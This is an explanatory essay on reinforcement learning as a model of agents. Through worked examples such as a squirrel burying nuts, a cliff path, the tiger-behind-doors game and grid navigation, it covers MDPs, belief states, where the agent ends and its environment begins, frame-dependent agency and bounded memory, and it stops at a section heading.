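# Reinforcement learning as a model of agents: delayed rewards, self-modelling agents and open worlds

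## The parts of the reinforcement learning model

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn what to do by trying things and receiving a score. The learner, called an agent, takes an action, sees what happens next and gets a number called a reward. Over time it should learn to act so that its total reward is as large as possible. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, whereas in supervised learning a program studies examples already labelled with the correct answer. An action can bring a reward long after the agent takes it, or reduce the reward now but increase it later, so the latest reward is often a poor guide to whether the latest action was good.

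Reinforcement learning is a kind of problem, a set of methods for solving it and the field that studies both. Engineers use the methods to build programs that play games and control robots. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to explain how animals and people learn, and some theorists hope to develop it into a general account of agency. All of them start from the same few parts.

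### The loop

The model has two halves. The agent is what chooses the actions. The environment is everything that answers them with observations and rewards. Time runs in steps, and a step can be a millisecond of motor control or the gap between two career decisions. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. At step t the agent has an observation, O_t.
2. It chooses an action, A_t.
3. The environment changes, partly because of the action, and returns a reward R_{t+1} together with a new observation O_{t+1}.
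4. The agent takes in both, and the loop starts again at step t + 1.

The history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. An agent could in principle consult all of it before every choice, but it gets longer at every step. So it helps to find a state, which is a summary of the history that is enough to predict what follows, given the next action. In chess, for example, a player who knows the position, whose turn it is, and a few facts about castling and repetition needs to know nothing else about the past moves.

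The Markov property is the condition that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is an environment with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards that has this property. The function p(s′, r | s, a) describes an MDP completely by giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. Murphy (2025) points out in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* that the Markov assumption loses no generality in principle, because one can always enlarge the state until it contains the whole past. In practice such a state is useless, because an agent never encounters the same one twice.

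Often the agent cannot see the state directly. A robot in a maze may be unable to tell where it is from the door in front of it, because other places in the maze may have a similar door. An MDP in which the agent gets only incomplete observations of the state is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

The agent chooses actions according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s). If the agent has no access to the state, the policy gives the probability of each action after each history.

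### A squirrel with one nut

A squirrel in autumn holds a nut. It can eat the nut now, for a reward of 1, or bury it and eat it in winter, when food is scarce, for a reward of 10 that comes twenty steps later. As an MDP:

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut in paw | Eat | End | 1 |
| Nut in paw | Bury | In the ground, 1 step | 0 |
| In the ground, k steps (k from 1 to 19) | Wait | In the ground, k + 1 steps | 0 |
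| In the ground, 20 steps (winter) | Dig up and eat | End | 10 |

The end state leads only to itself and gives no reward. Every transition is deterministic, and the squirrel has only one real decision, at the start.

The state includes the step count so that the Markov property holds. Suppose the state recorded only "in the ground, not yet winter". One more wait would then sometimes lead to winter and sometimes not, and anybody who knew the date of burial could predict which. The Markov property would fail because the state description left out relevant information.

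Suppose a jay robs some of the hiding places while the squirrel is elsewhere. The state now includes whether each nut is still there, because the reward for digging depends on it, but the squirrel sees the same snow either way. This makes the example a POMDP. The squirrel could still keep a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state given the history, and update it by Bayes' rule with each new observation. The belief state is all an optimal policy needs, but computing it and the policy that goes with it is, in Murphy's words, "wildly intractable" for POMDPs in general.

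### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The agent is after the return, the sum of future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + γ² R_{t+3} + …

An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every step forever has an infinite return without discounting, and a return of 1/(1 − γ) with any γ below 1. (Murphy writes r_t for the reward labelled R_{t+1} here, but the weights are the same.) For the squirrel, eating now gives a return of 1 and burying gives 10γ²⁰, so which return is larger depends on γ.

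The return can also be written recursively as G_t = R_{t+1} + γ G_{t+1}, which is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. Most of the theory depends on this recursive form.

Returns vary with luck and with what the agent goes on to do, so one takes an average. The value function v_π(s) is the return to be expected from state s under policy π. Put the recursion inside the average and the result is the Bellman equation:

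v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_{s′, r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v_π(s′) ]

The value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The bracketed term covers one possible outcome of one action. The inner sum averages over outcomes, weighted by their probability in the environment, and the outer sum averages over actions, weighted by how often the policy picks them. The inner sum alone is the value of taking action a in state s, written q_π(s, a).

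If the squirrel tosses a coin to decide whether to eat or bury the nut, the value of holding the nut is ½ × 1 + ½ × γ × (the value of "in the ground, 1 step"). While the nut is in the ground, the value of each state is γ times the value of the next. The value in winter is 10, so it is 10γ one step before winter and 10γ² two steps before.

For the best possible policy, replace the average over actions with a maximum:

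v*(s) = max_a Σ_{s′, r} p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v*(s′) ]

Values let an agent make a decision about something twenty steps away by looking only one step ahead. A squirrel that had the right value for "in the ground, 1 step" could multiply it by γ, compare the result with 1, and choose correctly without considering winter. But the squirrel first needs a way to get the right value.

### Where the model came from

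Richard Bellman supplied the equation in the 1950s as part of dynamic programming (also the title of his 1957 book), a way of solving such problems by working backwards from the end. The method requires knowing the whole function p in advance. Psychologists of animal learning had meanwhile spent decades studying trial and error, where the animal knows nothing in advance and repeats what has gone well. Marvin Minsky's *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence* brought a version of their problem into artificial intelligence in 1961. He called it the credit-assignment problem, which is how to divide the credit for a long strategy's success among the many decisions in it. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton took up trial-and-error learning at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, and in 1983 they and Charles Anderson published a simple algorithm that learned to balance a pole on a moving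 cart.

Christopher Watkins's recollection *Turing Award 2025* describes how the two lines met. In 1987, when Watkins was at the Philips research laboratories in England, Sutton gave him the pole-balancing paper at a workshop. He read it repeatedly on the flight home but could not see what theory would explain why it worked. In the company library he found a 1962 book on dynamic programming by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus, which had the theory but assumed that the entire MDP was known. So Watkins asked, "what if a small animal or agent were living inside an MDP?" Such an animal would meet one state at a time and have to find a good policy from that experience alone. He developed the answer in his doctoral thesis, which his web page *PhD Thesis* describes as treating reinforcement learning as "incremental dynamic programming". The thesis is best known for Q-learning, an algorithm that learns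 the values of actions directly from experience.

### Three uses of the same model

The squirrel's table can mean three quite different things, and people slide between them easily.

Read as a problem statement, the model defines the task of finding the policy with the highest expected return. Observations of real squirrels can't refute it, because it makes no claim about them, but it can still be the wrong problem. We can find out by solving it and examining the solution. If the best policy on paper would starve a real squirrel, perhaps because the table left out the jay, then the problem is stated wrongly, however well the algorithm performed. The same is true if the states omit information that any decent policy would need.

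A mechanism claim is the further claim that something inside the squirrel plays the part of values and that rewards change it. Brain recordings and the course of learning therefore count as evidence. If a hand-reared squirrel that has never seen a winter buries its first nut, it cannot have learned to do so from a reward of 10 that it never received. The claim that it did is then false, even if burying is the best action according to the table. A mechanism claim also has to cover exploration, meaning how often the agent tries something other than what currently looks best. Watkins remarks in *Turing Award 2025* that reinforcement learning supplies only half an algorithm, and that the control of exploration is the other half.

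An as-if description makes a much weaker claim, that the squirrel behaves as though it were maximizing this return, whatever produces the behaviour. Nothing found inside the animal's head can refute that claim, but a wrong prediction can. One test is to make the winter nut worth so little that eating now is the better policy, and see whether squirrels switch. The greater danger is a description that no behaviour could refute. If the squirrel's reward is set to 1 for whatever it did and 0 for everything else, any behaviour is optimal. An as-if description is therefore useful only if its author fixes the rewards and the discount factor beforehand, or tests them on situations that weren't used to choose them.

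Watkins (1989) had to keep these parts separate because his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, deals with all of them. It starts from behavioural ecology, where researchers use dynamic programming to calculate an animal's optimal policy, and argues that MDPs are a general formal model of the choices an animal faces. But Watkins did not find it plausible that animals carry out dynamic programming in the conventional way, so he looked for other ways of organizing the calculation that an animal might manage. One of them needs no model of the environment, and no memory of situations and actions beyond a short period. Watkins offered a proof that this method works, which he and Peter Dayan tightened in 1992. The proof shows that the method can solve the problem, but not that any animal uses it. An ecologist's successful predictions would not show that either, since an inherited habit could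 produce the same behaviour.

### A standard environment and no standard agent

The definitions above describe the environment in more detail than the agent. They give the environment a function p, a named property and an equation, but they give the agent only a policy and don't describe what is inside it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), a position paper, calls this the "environment spotlight". It identifies the MDP, or a relative such as the POMDP, as the canonical mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning, but finds no clear canonical model of an agent.

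Abel and colleagues think it would be a mistake to treat Q-learning as the general model of an agent, because it is only one example of the logic that could drive an agent, whereas the MDP describes a whole family of decision problems. In their view, without a general model of agents, the field struggles to define the difference between "model-based" agents, which plan with a model of the environment, and "model-free" agents, which do not use one, although some precise definitions exist. Questions about where an agent ends, or how limited memory affects it, are harder to put in general terms.

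The complaint is fair but easy to overstate. Murphy describes a generic agent, building on earlier proposals by Warren Powell and Sutton. The agent has an internal state, a function that updates this state after each action and observation, a policy that reads the state, and a learning algorithm that slowly alters the policy. Abel and colleagues themselves grant that several recent proposals agree on many aspects. But no such model of the agent yet has a body of results like those for MDPs, where one can prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists and that dynamic programming will find it.

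This hardly matters when reinforcement learning is used to state a problem, since the agent is then just whatever delivers the solution. It matters more to someone who claims that reinforcement learning is the mechanism inside a squirrel, because the standard theory describes the squirrel's world in detail but leaves them to fill in its internal workings.

### What the modeller has to choose

Anyone who applies the model to a real agent should settle first which of the three uses is meant, because that decides what would show the other choices to be wrong. Those choices are:

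- **The boundary.** Is the squirrel's hunger part of the agent or of the environment? Even the source of the reward is open. In Murphy's general picture the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with a goal, while in his definition of an MDP the environment sends them.
- **The step.** Twenty steps could be twenty days or twenty weeks, and a discount factor means nothing until somebody says which.
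- **The state, and how much of it the agent sees.** Leaving out the jay makes the example much easier to solve, and possibly wrong.
- **The actions.** The table has no entry for carrying the nut to another tree, so no policy can recommend it.
- **The reward.** The 10 might stand for calories, for the chance of surviving the winter or for expected offspring, and these need not rank the options alike.
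- **The discount factor and the ending.** The squirrel's task stops when it has eaten the nut. For a task that never stops, some modellers drop the discounted sum and use the average reward per step.
- **What the agent knows at the start, and how it learns the rest.** A squirrel born with the right policy and one that needs several winters to find it fit the same table.

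## Drawing the line between agent and environment

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018) treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A squirrel cannot decide to stop being hungry, so by this rule its hunger belongs to the environment, even though it is inside the squirrel.

The rule places the line inside the body. A person can decide to lift a cup, but a tired arm may not lift it, so the muscles and bones are part of the environment. So are the eyes and ears, because nobody can choose what they register. The same applies to a robot's motors and sensors. The agent is only the part that chooses. The line marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. Someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

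The source of the reward also counts as part of the environment, even though a squirrel's brain presumably works out how good a nut was. A squirrel that could set this number at will would set it as high as possible and never look for another nut. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) uses a different convention, in which a utility function scores the whole history of the world and lies outside both the agent and the environment. The function defines the designer's problem, and the agent may carry a copy of it but doesn't have to. This convention suits a robot, which has a designer. A squirrel has none, so the modeller has to supply the function and justify the choice.

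Most of the difficulty is in deciding what an agent can control "arbitrarily". Someone learning to ride a bicycle cannot control the wobble at first but can a year later. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that even the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding. What counts as an action also depends on the length of a step. Nobody can get fit in a second, but getting fit could be an action in a model whose steps last several months.

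The rule also assumes that the agent can be cleanly separated from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) identifies this as an assumption of traditional models of rational action. A later section covers agents whose workings follow the environment's dynamics.

### A path beside a cliff

Suppose a walker can reach a village by two paths. The safe path gives a reward of 8. The short path gives a reward of 10, but two of its steps run beside a cliff, and a fall ends the walk with a reward of −100. One move in ten is random, and half of the random moves beside the cliff go over the edge. The other random moves do no harm, and rewards are not discounted.

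If the randomness belongs to the agent, the agent can stop it. Perhaps the walker has been exploring the terrain and now knows enough. It can then walk straight and collect 10 for certain, so the short path is best.

If the randomness belongs to the environment, perhaps because the ground is icy, the walker has to live with it. Each step beside the cliff carries a 5% chance of a fall. The chance of surviving both steps is 0.95² = 0.9025, which leaves a 0.0975 chance of falling, and the short path is worth

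0.9025 × 10 − 0.0975 × 100 = −0.725

The safe path is now better by a wide margin. The short path would beat it only if fewer than about 1.8% of moves were random.

A walker who takes the short path and keeps making random moves can expect −0.725 under either description, but walking straight is an available policy only in the first. A modeller who puts the randomness on the wrong side of the line between agent and environment will therefore misjudge how cautious the walker is, either mistaking sensible behaviour for timidity or failing to recognise recklessness.

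### What moves with the line

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the problem is general, though most of its cases change what the agent observes, not its actions. For example, a program that plays a video game often shrinks the image before a neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent, which then receives the full screen, or as part of the environment, which then sends a smaller image. The program does the same thing either way, but the optimal value function will generally be different.

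His smallest example has two states, A and B, which come up equally often. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. Suppose a learner cannot tell A from B and predicts 0.5 every time. If this limitation is part of the agent, the environment has two states with values 1 and 0, and the prediction is wrong in both. If it is part of the environment, there is one state with a random reward and a value of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. Under a standard type of performance guarantee, the learner's guaranteed return is 0.5 on the second description but only −0.5 on the first. Its actual average return is 0.5 on both, because it has only one action.

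Jiang lists the quantities that depend on where the line between agent and environment is drawn, including the value functions, the optimal policy and its expected return, and the Bellman error, which measures how far a set of values is from satisfying the Bellman equation. The expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions does not depend on the line. One can estimate this return by running the policy many times and averaging the returns, without specifying where the agent ends.

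We can push the line to an extreme by rolling all the dice before the walk begins and including the results in the starting state. Every later step is then deterministic, and any reinforcement learning problem can take this form. But the optimal policy now requires an agent that knows the results in advance. On the cliff, this agent takes the short path when the dice are harmless and the safe path when they are not, for an expected return of 0.9025 × 10 + 0.0975 × 8 = 9.805.

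| Where the random moves belong | Best policy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, which can stop them | Short path, walking straight | 10 |
| The environment | Safe path | 8 |
| The starting state, which the agent can read | Short path unless a fall is coming | 9.805 |

No real walker can follow the policy in the last row, but simulators make it easy to compute such a policy by accident. A planner that saves and restores the computer's whole memory also restores the random number generator, so it plans as if nothing were random. Jiang constructs a case in which a learner gains nothing by copying such a planner. The task ends in a guess, and earlier actions can improve the odds of guessing right. The planner can see the answer, so it doesn't need those actions and doesn't demonstrate them to the learner, which can't see the answer.

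Data will not always show where to draw the line either. Suppose there are so many states that none comes up twice in the sample. Jiang proves that no method can then do noticeably better than guessing at whether a reward of 0 or 1 is truly random or depends on state details that the learner ignores. An experimenter who can return to exactly the same state can find out by trying again.

### Four conditions and what each one needs

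The walker and the game-playing program are agents under all of these descriptions, and the only doubt is about where each agent ends and its environment begins. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent at all depends on the same kind of choices.

Abel and colleagues start from *Defining Agency* (2009), by the philosophers and cognitive scientists Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, and divide its definition into four conditions. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its actions in light of them. (The 2009 paper counts three conditions because it combines the last two.) According to Abel and colleagues, nobody can check any of these conditions without first making some independent commitment, and they call the set of commitments a reference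 frame.

Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of the person or as another object, depending on what the person is doing with it. Anna Harutyunyan notes in *What is an agent?* (2020) that one could plausibly draw the line on either side of the stick. Abel and colleagues drew on her essay in *Three Dogmas* when they criticized the environment spotlight. A notebook raises the same question about memory, which the next section covers.

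**Source of action.** A bird is the source of its wings' flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Making this distinction requires a set of causal variables, and the choice of variables can change what counts as the source.

Goals are very easy to attribute. We can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everybody that it is a rock, and that a broken thermostat with a constant output has the goal of giving that output. Behaviour alone does not rule such goals out, which is also a problem for anyone who wants to infer an agent's goals by watching it. The modeller therefore needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from silly ones.

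A fixed policy produces different actions in different states, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself must change.

The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work. The proof would need to fill a gap, because agency might not depend on the frame even if each condition does. A system could fail at least one condition in every frame, or meet all four in every frame that anyone would take seriously, as a healthy adult seems to.

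### Finding an agent by intervention

The paper bases its account of the source of action on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3.

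The causal model has three variables, namely the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism, which is the rule that produces the variable from its causes. The experimenter changes one mechanism, lets the mouse find out through repeated trials, and watches whether the mouse's decision rule changes:

1. Put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9. The mouse switches to going left, so its decision rule responds to the cheese.
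2. Put the cheese back and make the ice so bad that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. Again it switches to going left, so the rule responds to the ice.
3. Hand out cheese regardless of the mouse's position. The mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about position only as a means to cheese.
4. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice. It stops adapting to where the cheese is, so it had been adapting because of what its choices would bring about.

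The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, and its purpose is to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right model under quite demanding assumptions. For instance, the agent must respond optimally to every intervention, so the proof does not cover a mouse that is slow to learn. The procedure also counts a human and a robot with exactly the same goal as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues treat as an error.

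The same kind of experiment would help with the cliff. We could raise the penalty for a fall from 100 to 1,000, make sure the walker knows, and count its random moves near the edge. If they become rarer, the walker controls them. But a program with a fixed rate of random exploration would keep exploring at the same rate, although its programmer could quickly change it.

The thermostat raises the same difficulty. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. The same is true of most policies that reinforcement learning produces. The training process would adapt to a changed environment, but the finished policy is frozen.

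The choice of variables matters even within one such process. A model of how a thermometer comes to exist might include its blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, since a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out only the correctness of the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal of the blueprint. All three are reasonable descriptions.

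Yet some descriptions are wrong. An actor-critic program has a critic, which predicts the reward for each action, and an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of this program and one in a coarser model, and they accept both models. They reject a model in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the program is not trying to influence its reward. Once the modeller has picked the variables, the experiment determines which of them are decisions.

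### Does dependence on a frame make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but there can still be one right answer once the frame is fixed. The speed of a train, for example, depends on the frame of reference, but it has one correct value in each frame, and physicists have a rule for converting it to any other. For agency, Kenton and colleagues supply something like the one right answer for a given set of variables. Nobody has a general conversion rule for agency, although Jiang's work identifies one quantity, the return of a fixed policy, that stays the same when the boundary moves.

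The enactive school in biology and philosophy, which explains minds through the way living things maintain themselves, would object that organisms make their own boundaries, with or without an observer. A cell builds its own membrane, the membrane holds in the chemicals that build it, and if the process stops, the cell falls apart. This gives the cell some goals, since whatever keeps the process going is good for it whether or not anyone is watching. Barandiaran and his co-authors belong to this school. Their paper requires a system to define its own individuality, which is a much stronger condition than having a boundary, so the 2025 argument weakens the condition before showing that it depends on a frame. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, also separate a system's own organization from an observer's interpretation and ground agency in a self-referential loop within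 the system's dynamics.

This is a good reply about individuality, but it does not remove the need for frames. The membrane marks where the cell ends, but a model of behaviour may still need a different line. Sutton and Barto's rule puts a person's muscles outside the agent, although the body grows and repairs them just as it does the brain. The reply doesn't settle the case of the stick either, because the body doesn't grow or repair the stick. A thermostat produces no boundary of its own, so on this view it is not an agent. That may be true, but it is little help to an engineer deciding what to put in the model.

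Abel and colleagues could answer that requiring self-production is just one more commitment, as any definition is. In that sense, whether Pluto is a planet is frame-dependent too. Their claim is interesting only when people who accept the same definition still reach different conclusions, as the thermometer's modellers did.

One way to choose a frame draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of treating a system as having beliefs and desires when that is useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that this could become a principle for selecting frames by predictive or explanatory power, though they think it unclear which principles are defensible. The principle handles easy cases well. Attributing to a rock the goal of rolling downhill adds nothing to what we can predict from the slope. But if we treat a working thermostat as having the goal of keeping the room at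 20°C, we can predict that the heating will come on when somebody opens a window in winter, without knowing anything about the wiring. That prediction fails if the heater has become a cooler, and a frame that includes the designers is then better for predicting what the next thermostat will look like.

Which boundary between agent and environment is better depends on what one wants to explain. A neuroscientist studying how a tennis player selects a shot has good reason to count the player's arm as environment. A coach planning a year of training might not, since over a year the player can choose to strengthen it. We need to decide between the two boundaries only if both people use their models to predict the same thing, such as how often a tired player will come to the net. If one model predicts this better, its boundary is better for that purpose.

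## Choosing the state and the memory

The boundary between agent and environment determines what the agent observes, but a single observation is rarely enough to serve as a state. For example, a photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show which way the ball is moving. An earlier photograph would help to predict where the ball goes next, so the latest one alone lacks the Markov property.

An agent could keep the whole history, which loses no information, but the same history never comes up twice. It could instead keep a belief state, which gives a probability for each hidden state. Or it could move among a fixed number of internal states as observations come in, and forget some of the past.

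### A tiger behind one of two doors

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains belief states with a game. There is a tiger behind one of two closed doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1. It then hears a growl that seems to come from the tiger's door 85% of the time and from the other door 15% of the time.

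At first the agent gives each door a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance of hearing that growl if it were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After one growl on the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

and after a second growl on the left it is

(0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

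If the second growl had come from the right, the probability would have gone back to 0.5. The probability depends only on how many more growls the agent has heard from one side than from the other. Six growls from the left and four from the right leave the agent exactly as confident as two from the left and none from the right.

If b is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right door has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. An agent with only one action left should open the right door if b is above 0.9 and the left door if b is below 0.1. Otherwise it should listen, because the reward of −1 for listening is better than the expected reward for opening either door. At b = 0.5, that expected reward is −45.

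An agent with more time can also act on what it hears. Suppose that the game ends when a door opens and that rewards are not discounted. The agent can then choose in advance how large a lead to wait for:

| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward for opening the other door | Average number of listens | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
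| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

A lead of three is best here. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues solve, the game continues after each opening with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door, so extra listening also delays the next prize. They discount later rewards and find that the agent should open a door as soon as it has a lead of two.

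An agent that remembered only the more likely door could not do this, because it would treat 0.51 and 0.97 alike. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models playing the tiger game. Some agents kept no belief and others kept one in ordinary words, but both kinds acted on the first sound in all 40 games. Each kind won 32 games, for an average return of −12. The paper's explanation is that an agent needs an explicit probability to accumulate evidence before it acts.

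### When the hidden state moves

The tiger stays put while the agent listens. If the hidden state can change, the agent first has to work out where its action may have led, and only then take account of the observation:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) Σ_s p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum is the probability of reaching s′, calculated before the agent observes o, and the first factor is the probability of observing o in s′. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

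Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the others look identical. The robot starts in square 1, 2 or 4 with equal probability and tries to move east. It moves east nine times in ten and west otherwise, unless a wall at either end stops it. If it doesn't see the goal after one move, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still doesn't see the goal, they are 0.1, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is now fairly sure that it is in square 4, although that square looks the same as squares 1 and 2.

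Nothing else about the past would improve the robot's predictions, so the belief state has the Markov property. But Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, point out that calculating it takes a lot of computation and requires a correct model of the environment, which an agent that is still learning does not have.

A particle filter reduces the calculation by replacing the full set of probabilities with a sample of guesses. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes how this works in the tiger game, where a growl on the left gives each guess of "left" a weight of 0.85 and each guess of "right" 0.15. Setting these weights requires knowing how reliable the growls are, so the filter still needs a model.

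### Bounded agents

A real agent has finite memory. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define a bounded agent by a finite set of internal states, one of which is the starting state, together with an update rule u and a policy π:

s_t = u(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), and the probability of action a is π(a | s_t)

The internal state includes everything about the agent that can change, such as what it has learned, so a learning algorithm is part of the update rule. Although "state" can also mean a summary that suffices for prediction, an internal state need not be one.

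Five internal states are enough for the repeated tiger game, one for each lead from two on the left to two on the right. The agent listens in the middle three states, opens a door in the outer two, and then returns to a lead of zero. It acts exactly as an agent with the full belief state would, without ever calculating a probability. If growls are right only 65% of the time, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent has to wait for a lead of five, which by the same count takes eleven states. The game still has the same number of doors and actions, so we can't tell how much memory a problem requires from its size. A later section covers worlds for which no internal state is large enough.

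Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which an internal state is as good as the whole history. Given the next action, the state must predict both the expected reward and the next internal state as well as the history does. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The five-state tiger agent would fail them if it kept listening with a lead of two, because it couldn't record a lead of three, but it never listens at that point.

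The simplest internal state is a window of the last few observations, which would show which way the ball is moving. But the window can fill up with useless detail while an important earlier event drops out. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Hadi summarizes a talk at which the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that theories and causal models also compress a long history into a manageable state. A child who has worked out that a switch controls a lamp can forget most of the times she pressed it.

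### Situations that look alike

State aliasing occurs when two histories lead to the same internal state. The agent then has to treat them the same way, even when they call for different actions.

Suppose that each morning a squirrel can either visit a berry bush or stay at home and eat bark. Bark always gives a reward of 6. The bush gives 10 if the squirrel left it alone the day before and 0 otherwise, because the berries need a day to ripen. The squirrel cannot see the bush from its nest, so every morning looks the same.

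A squirrel with no memory and a fixed rule can eat bark every day for an average reward of 6, or visit the bush every day for an average of 0. It can do slightly better by choosing at random. If it visits the bush with probability p, its average reward is 10p(1 − p) + 6(1 − p), which peaks at 6.4 when p = 0.2. With two internal states, "visited yesterday" and "did not", it can alternate between the bush and bark and average 8.

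An MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, so an agent that does better by choosing actions at random must be missing part of the state. Kaelbling and colleagues note that robots which map each observation to a fixed action tend to get stuck in loops, and that some randomness can get them out. A later section covers a well-known case, the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell two motorway exits apart.

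A clock can also make up for some missing memory. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) describes an endless row of cells, many of which look alike. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent on, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule based on the current observation returns about 4.0, because it makes a mistake at every third step. An agent that knows its position never makes a mistake and gets 10. If the rule can vary over a repeating cycle of three steps, the return rises to about 7.5, and a cycle of nine gives 9.6. A cycle of four gives only 6.2, less than a cycle of three, so more memory doesn't necessarily help if it has the wrong structure.

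### Memory outside the agent

The squirrel also wouldn't need the second internal state if it left a twig by its nest whenever it visited the bush. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made another particular observation earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page, and when she later sees the folded page, she knows that she has seen it unfolded.

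Any history that contains an artifact can provably lose at least one observation without becoming less informative about the next observation. The artifact already implies the earlier observation, so there is no need to store both. The proof requires the artifact to show when the earlier observation happened as well as what it was. A folded corner in a real book doesn't meet this condition, because it shows where the reader stopped but not on which evening.

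Martin and colleagues' experiments instead measure how large a learner must be to find its way to a goal. The learner moves around a 13 × 13 grid, gets a reward of 1 at the goal and then starts again. It sees an image of the cells around it, which are marked by specks of noise and, in some versions, a visible path. The experiments tested two kinds of learner, each with thirty random starting points. One used Q-learning with a weighted sum of pixels, and the other was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

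Q-learners with 16 weights per action collected an average total reward of about 6,467 when the shortest path was visible. Without a visible path, Q-learners with 64 weights per action averaged only about 1,921, while the next size up, with 256, averaged about 6,842 and so caught up with the 16-weight learners that could see the path. The number of weights also determines how much of the image a Q-learner sees, so the larger learners had a wider view as well as more capacity.

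Other paths helped less. A path that led towards the goal and then veered away helped some Q-learners, but no DQN with such a path matched a larger DQN without any path. A random path did not help Q-learners with 16 weights.

The shortest path is weak evidence of external memory. The experimenters drew it in advance, so it shows the learner where to go rather than where it has been. A signpost also shows a traveller where to go, but we wouldn't normally call it the traveller's memory.

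A better test is the version in which the learner leaves a fading trail as it moves. The saving was statistically significant at only one size, where Q-learners with 256 weights and a trail did better than those with 400 weights and no trail. But without a trail, learners with 400 weights did slightly worse than those with 256, so they were easy to beat. DQN could not learn a good policy with a changing trail, and Martin and colleagues left it out of that test.

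### Is the notebook part of the mind?

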